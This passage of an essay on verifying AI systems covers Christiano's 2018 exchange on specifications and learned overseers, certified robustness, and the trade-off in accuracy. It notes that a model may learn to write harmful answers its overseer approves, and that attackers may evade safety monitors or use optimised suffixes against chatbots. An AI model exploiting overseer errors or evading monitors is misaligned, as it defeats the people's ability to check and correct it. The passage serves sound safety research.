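An external check and a certificate both require somebody to state what must not happen. That is easy when the instruction is "delete only the machines on this list" and harder when it is "clean up the machines I no longer need." When Christiano argued for verification in 2018, a commenter objected that the need for a specification looked like a deal-breaker, because nobody can write a good one for what we want from an AI system.

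Christiano had made the same point in the post and suggested three ways around it, though he considered none of them satisfactory alone. One is to train a model of a human overseer and use its judgement as the specification. This model can be very slow, because the deployed system never has to run it. Verification would then transfer the reliability of the slow model to a fast one.

His second answer is to build a trusted overseer in stages. If developers trust a model of some simple process, such as one person answering easy questions, they can combine many copies of it into a more capable overseer, verify a new model against that overseer, and repeat. The first stage would still need a specification, but its questions could be narrow enough to make a guarantee feasible. His third answer is to extend whatever checker is available to the enlarged set of inputs described earlier.

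The commenter accepted that guarantees might in theory pass from one model to another but expected this to take a great deal of computation, since most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification. An overseer that took one second per answer would need about 15,000 years to judge the model's answers to all 5 × 10¹¹ prompts in the radius-2 region. A verifier would have to analyse the overseer's network along with the model's.

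Christiano replied that if the overseer takes only somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should also take only somewhat more. The commenter thought that a worst-case guarantee would require orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that complex environments would raise the ratio further. Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds when the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses most of the model's capacity. "Never delete what the user didn't name" is easy to satisfy, because a model can do so by deleting nothing. He also limited the goal to failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm, leaving out honest mistakes. That would exclude the deleted home folder and perhaps the virtual machines.

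Nobody has been able to test this disagreement on a chatbot. In 2026, verifiers still relied on sampled estimates for GPT-2's next token, even with only one network to analyse.

An overseer that is itself a learned model adds another weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main one, and argues that the main model may learn to exploit their errors. Even very strong systems have such errors. The team trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo 97% of the time, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won by playing the game, without tampering with KataGo's input. If a model learns to write harmful answers that its overseer approves, a proof that the overseer approves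 every answer in a region will succeed even when those harmful answers are among them.

### Where regions match a real attack

Some attackers do stay close to a known text. Spammers misspell words that filters look for, but readers still have to understand the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley on a spam filter built to withstand this tactic. A certificate that counts character edits suits this attack, since each misspelling adds to the count and too many make the message unreadable. Optimised suffixes are also a real attack on chatbots, and a proof against suffixes of up to 20 tokens remains valid when someone invents a better way to search for them.

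By 2018, three papers had shown that a combined 18 defences without proofs were less robust than their inventors had reported. A certificate with a sound proof can't fail this way inside its region, but mistakes in the mathematics or the software can invalidate a certificate, as they did for some of the language-model methods described earlier.

Certifying a detector is also useful in practice, because deployed systems contain detectors. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of its safeguards, which include protections trained into the model, real-time checks during generation, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but can also miss problems or flag legitimate work. A certificate for one such component could rule out the easiest ways to evade it, so attackers would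 have to do something more elaborate or more likely to trigger the other safeguards.

Whether this is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Goodfellow calculated that one defence for image classifiers was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker. The same calculation works for Jia and colleagues' film-review networks. Training on the bounds reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% but raised it from 7.9% to 75.0% under attack. If a is the share of reviews under attack, the certified network makes fewer errors when

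67.1a > 8(1 − a),

that is, when a is above about 11%. This assumes that all errors are equally costly and that attackers use only the listed substitutes. For a filter guarding against something much worse than a mislabelled film review, a missed attack could cost far more than a false alarm, and the certified network would then be the better choice at a much lower rate of attack.
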